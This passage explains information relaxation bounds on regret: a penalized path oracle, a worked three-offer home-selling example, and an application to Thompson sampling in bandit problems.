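Doubling T shows how fast regret grows, but not how much of it a better policy could avoid. Against a path oracle, part of the regret is the value of perfect information, which is hard to calculate when nobody can compute the best policy. Brown, Smith and Sun (2010), in *Information Relaxations and Duality in Stochastic Dynamic Programs*, estimate this value by letting the oracle see the future but penalizing it for using what it sees.

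The charge must average zero for every policy without foresight, so that it doesn't change such a policy's expected total. The oracle could always copy the best of these policies, so its expected total after charges is still an upper limit on what any of them can earn on average.

For example, a homeowner receives three offers, one after another, and must accept or reject each on the spot. Each offer is equally likely to be 0, 50 or 100 (in thousands of dollars). An owner who takes the first offer above zero gets 72.2 on average. The path oracle takes the highest of the three and gets 83.3 on average, so the owner's average regret is 11.1.

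Now charge the oracle each time it waits for another offer. The charge is the next offer minus 50, which is negative if the offer turns out to be low. An owner without foresight pays nothing on average, because the mean offer is 50. After charges, the oracle's choices are:

- accept the first offer and receive its value;
- accept the second offer and receive 50, whatever that offer is;
- accept the third offer and receive 100 minus the second offer.

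The oracle gets 100 if the first offer is 100 or the second is 0, which happens five times in nine, and 50 otherwise, for an average of 77.8. No policy can average more than this, so at least 5.5 of the owner's 11.1 in regret is unavoidable. The limit is exact in this small problem because an owner who holds out for 100 in the first round, then takes anything above zero in the second, also averages 77.8.

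A poorly chosen charge makes the limit looser, but the limit is still valid. With half the charge, it is 79.6. The ideal charge removes exactly the benefit of foresight, but computing it requires the value of the best policy from every state. Brown and Smith (2022), in a tutorial on the method, recommend charges based on approximate values and warn that the limit is often quite weak without a charge. An ordinary simulation can estimate the limit by drawing many futures, finding the oracle's best plan after charges in each one, and averaging the results.

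The method can also separate avoidable regret from the regret that any learner must incur. *Thompson Sampling with Information Relaxation Penalties* (Min, Maglaras and Moallemi, 2019) applies it to bandits with a known prior. The paper's oracle sees all future rewards, but for the nth trial of an action it receives only the mean that a learner would estimate from the first n − 1 trials. In a test with five actions and 500 rounds, one of the paper's policies earned 88% as much as an oracle that knew the true means and 94% as much as the paper's oracle. About half of the 12-percentage-point shortfall against the oracle that knew the true means was therefore unavoidable under any policy.
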